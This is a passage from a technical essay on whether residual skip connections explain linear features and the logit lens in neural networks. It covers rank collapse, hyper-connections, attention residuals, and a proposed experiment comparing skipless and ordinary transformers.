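Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, show how misleading a poorly matched pair could be. They trained 48 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with eight of each kind at each depth, and measured the effective rank of their activations. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the activation matrix, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

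It is 1 if all activations lie along one direction and 10 if they are spread equally over ten. The table gives averages, with the rank measured in the last block.

| Layers | Test accuracy with skip connections | Without | Effective rank with skip connections | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76.2% | 68.0% | 72.7 | 29.7 |
| 6 | 72.3% | 62.8% | 71.2 | 22.9 |
| 9 | 77.2% | 49.2% | 75.1 | 13.5 |

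Two of the eight skipless models with nine layers collapsed to a rank of about 1 and classified images no better than chance, but none of the models with skip connections did.

If all of a network's vectors lie along one direction, a probe can't tell apart concepts that need different directions, and no lens can recover a prediction that depends on the context. Both methods would fail because the network had lost the information, whatever role addition plays in representing it. Comparing a collapsed model with an ordinary transformer would therefore make skip connections look essential for linear features, even though the *Cutting the Skip* models show that features can be readable without them. Li and Papyan faced a version of this problem when their deeper network without skip connections failed to converge.

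The collapse seems to come from the start of training rather than from anything the network learns. Gowda and Mittal also trained thousands of MLPs. In one set of 6,804, every network that was collapsed at the end of training had already collapsed after one step. About two thirds of these started with weights of rank 1, but 29% of the networks with ordinary initial weights also collapsed. This fits the success of *Cutting the Skip*, which prevents the problem by changing the initial weights.

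A low rank is not always harmful, however. Another measure, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. One convolutional network had a stable rank of 1.05 in its narrowest layer, but an effective rank of about 10, and still classified 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The two measures can differ this much because the largest singular value dominates the stable rank. Singular values of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for example, give a stable rank of 1.04 but an effective rank of 2.7, and the smaller directions may still carry useful information. A fair comparison should therefore match the networks on performance first and use rank only as a further check.

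### Replacing addition with learned mixing

Some newer designs keep a path around each layer but replace the simple sum with a learned combination. They make it possible to test which feature of the skip connection matters. In hyper-connections, the model keeps several residual streams instead of one. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, write the update for the "manifold-constrained" version as

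$$X_{l+1} = H_{\mathrm{res}} X_l + H_{\mathrm{post}}^\top F_l(H_{\mathrm{pre}} X_l)$$

where $X_l$ has one row for each stream. $H_{\mathrm{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $H_{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the streams with each other.

This mixing leaves the layers tied to the same coordinates. It combines the first coordinate of one stream with the first coordinates of the others, never with their second coordinates. A change of coordinates $Q$ turns $X_l$ into $X_l Q^\top$, and since

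$$H_{\mathrm{res}}(X_l Q^\top) = (H_{\mathrm{res}} X_l)Q^\top$$

it passes through the mixing unchanged. As in an ordinary transformer, the same $Q$ then has to apply at every layer. Premise 2 therefore predicts that directions are as comparable across layers with hyper-connections as with simple addition.

The manifold constraint preserves even more. It requires the entries of $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ to be nonnegative and every row and column to add up to 1. Suppose two streams hold (2, 0) and (0, 2), and each keeps three quarters of its own vector and takes a quarter of the other's. They become (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and their total is still (2, 2). If $S_l$ is the total over all streams and $h_l$ is the sum of the entries of $H_{\mathrm{post}}$, then

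$$S_{l+1} = S_l + h_l\,F_l(H_{\mathrm{pre}} X_l)$$

So the total is again a running sum of the layers' outputs, each with its own weight. If the output matrix reads this total, every layer has a direct path to the logits, and training can push the middle layers to write along the directions that the output matrix reads. Under premise 3, the logit lens should then work about as well on the total as in an ordinary transformer, though it may work less well on a single stream. Without the constraint, mixing can enlarge the total at each layer or shrink it, as a skip connection that multiplies its input by 0.5 would.

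Attention residuals change the skip connections further. In Ji and colleagues' simplified description, the model forms a weighted sum $\sum_r a_r h_r$ of several earlier representations $h_r$, with learned weights that can depend on the input. Each weight is a single number, so the layers still share the same coordinates, and premise 2 makes the same prediction as before. But different layers can use different weights, so there is no longer one running vector. If an early layer's output has almost no weight in the final sum, training puts little direct pressure on that layer to write what the output matrix reads. Premise 3 therefore predicts that the logit lens works better on layers with larger final weights.

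Researchers also have to decide what the logit lens means for such designs. The ordinary version in effect sets the later layers' outputs to zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies it to a chess-playing transformer that normalizes the running vector after each addition. It zeroes the later layers' outputs but keeps the later normalization steps. With learned mixing, one could likewise keep the mixing. In a skipless transformer, however, zeroing a later layer's output leaves nothing to read, so one can only apply the output matrix directly to the middle vector.

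Peng and colleagues studied how a trained model uses its streams. They trained a manifold-constrained model with four streams and 781 million parameters and released it publicly. At a given layer, they set two streams to zero, measured how much the predictions changed, and then restored one of the two. They scored the restored stream by the share of the change that it undid:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{one stream restored}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{both streams zero}}}$$

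KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new predictions are from the original ones. Averaged over layers, restoring one stream recovered between 58% and 84% of the change, depending on the pair. In some pairs, such as streams 0 and 2, the two streams were nearly interchangeable, and restoring either one recovered 75–81%. In others, one stream recovered more than the other. For example, when the researchers removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 recovered 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%.

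The streams thus contain much of the same information, as expected, because the model keeps mixing them. This is only weak evidence about whether they store a concept along the same direction. Peng and colleagues also compared the streams with centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that does not change when either stream is rotated, so two streams can score high even if they use different directions. They did not apply a lens. The model is also fairly weak, passing the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

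### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most direct test would compare residual-free language models with matched ordinary ones. Ji and colleagues' 24-layer design is a good starting point. At the speeds they report, one run of the smaller model takes about 8 hours on four H100 processors without skip connections and 9 hours with them. Training three designs with five random seeds each would take roughly 500 processor-hours.

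The three designs would be an ordinary transformer, one without skip connections, and one that keeps only the skip connections around attention. In the third design, each block can use its own coordinates, as Karbevski and Mijoski showed for models without normalization. This design would be especially informative if it trained as well as Babariya's small model did, because it would lack shared coordinates with little loss of performance.

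All three should use the same initialization, optimizer and attention scaling. The ordinary models will probably reach a lower loss, so researchers should also test checkpoints of them whose loss matches the final loss of the skipless models. A skipless model that has collapsed to a low effective rank should count as a training failure, not as evidence about addition.

Ji and colleagues describe $W_O W_V$ as starting close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Taken literally, this means that attention initially copies each token's vector in the same coordinates, so a lens might work on the trained model partly because of the initial weights. Giving each layer its own random rotation, as in *Cutting the Skip*, would remove this advantage. The input and output matrices should also be separate, since tying them can make the lens return the current token.

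Researchers would then run all three lenses at every layer and compare their outputs with the model's final predictions. The failed replication on GPT-2 showed that a lens can score well just by favouring common words, so a useful baseline is to rotate the middle vectors at random before applying the output matrix. If the logit lens does no better than this baseline on the skipless models, it is not decoding their middle vectors.

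Researchers could test premise 2 by training a probe for a concept such as plural nouns at one layer and trying it at another. If it fails, they could fit a single rotation between the two layers on one set of texts and use it to try the probe again on different texts. If the probe now works, the layers represent the concept similarly but in different coordinates.

The steering tests should use two kinds of direction. The first is the average difference between activations with and without a concept, computed at the layer where the researchers will add it. They could also add two of these directions at once to check whether the concepts combine. The second is a word's row of the output matrix. When Zahedi and colleagues added this row to an ordinary transformer's activations, even at fairly early layers, the word usually became the top prediction. A skipless model has no direct path to carry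 the row to the output, so if addition explains this effect, the row should do no better than a random direction.

The table compares three positions by what each predicts for a well-trained skipless model.

| Test on the skipless model | Addition explains both properties | Addition explains only the logit lens | Addition only makes training easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fails | Fails | Works |
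| Tuned and Jacobian lenses | Fail | Work | Work |
| Probes on new texts | Fail | Work | Work |
| Probe moved to another layer | Fails | Fails without a fitted rotation | Works |
| Steering with a concept's direction at that layer | Fails | Works | Works |
| Steering with a row of the output matrix | Fails | Fails | Works |

The probe results from *Cutting the Skip* count against the first position, at least for images. If the last position is right, something in training, perhaps weight decay, would have to align a skipless model's middle layers with the output's coordinates, because nothing in the architecture does.

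The logit lens could also work on the skipless models but less well than on the ordinary ones, which would mean that addition is helpful but not necessary. Detecting this would require training each design with several seeds, because the difference has to be larger than the variation between models of the same design.

The predictions about learned mixing could be tested without new training by applying the lenses to existing models. Peng and colleagues' four-stream model is public, and so are three smaller models, each with 0.6 billion parameters, that Ji and colleagues used to compare ordinary skip connections with two forms of attention residuals. The three smaller models did not all train on sequences of the same length, so a difference between them might not come from their connections.
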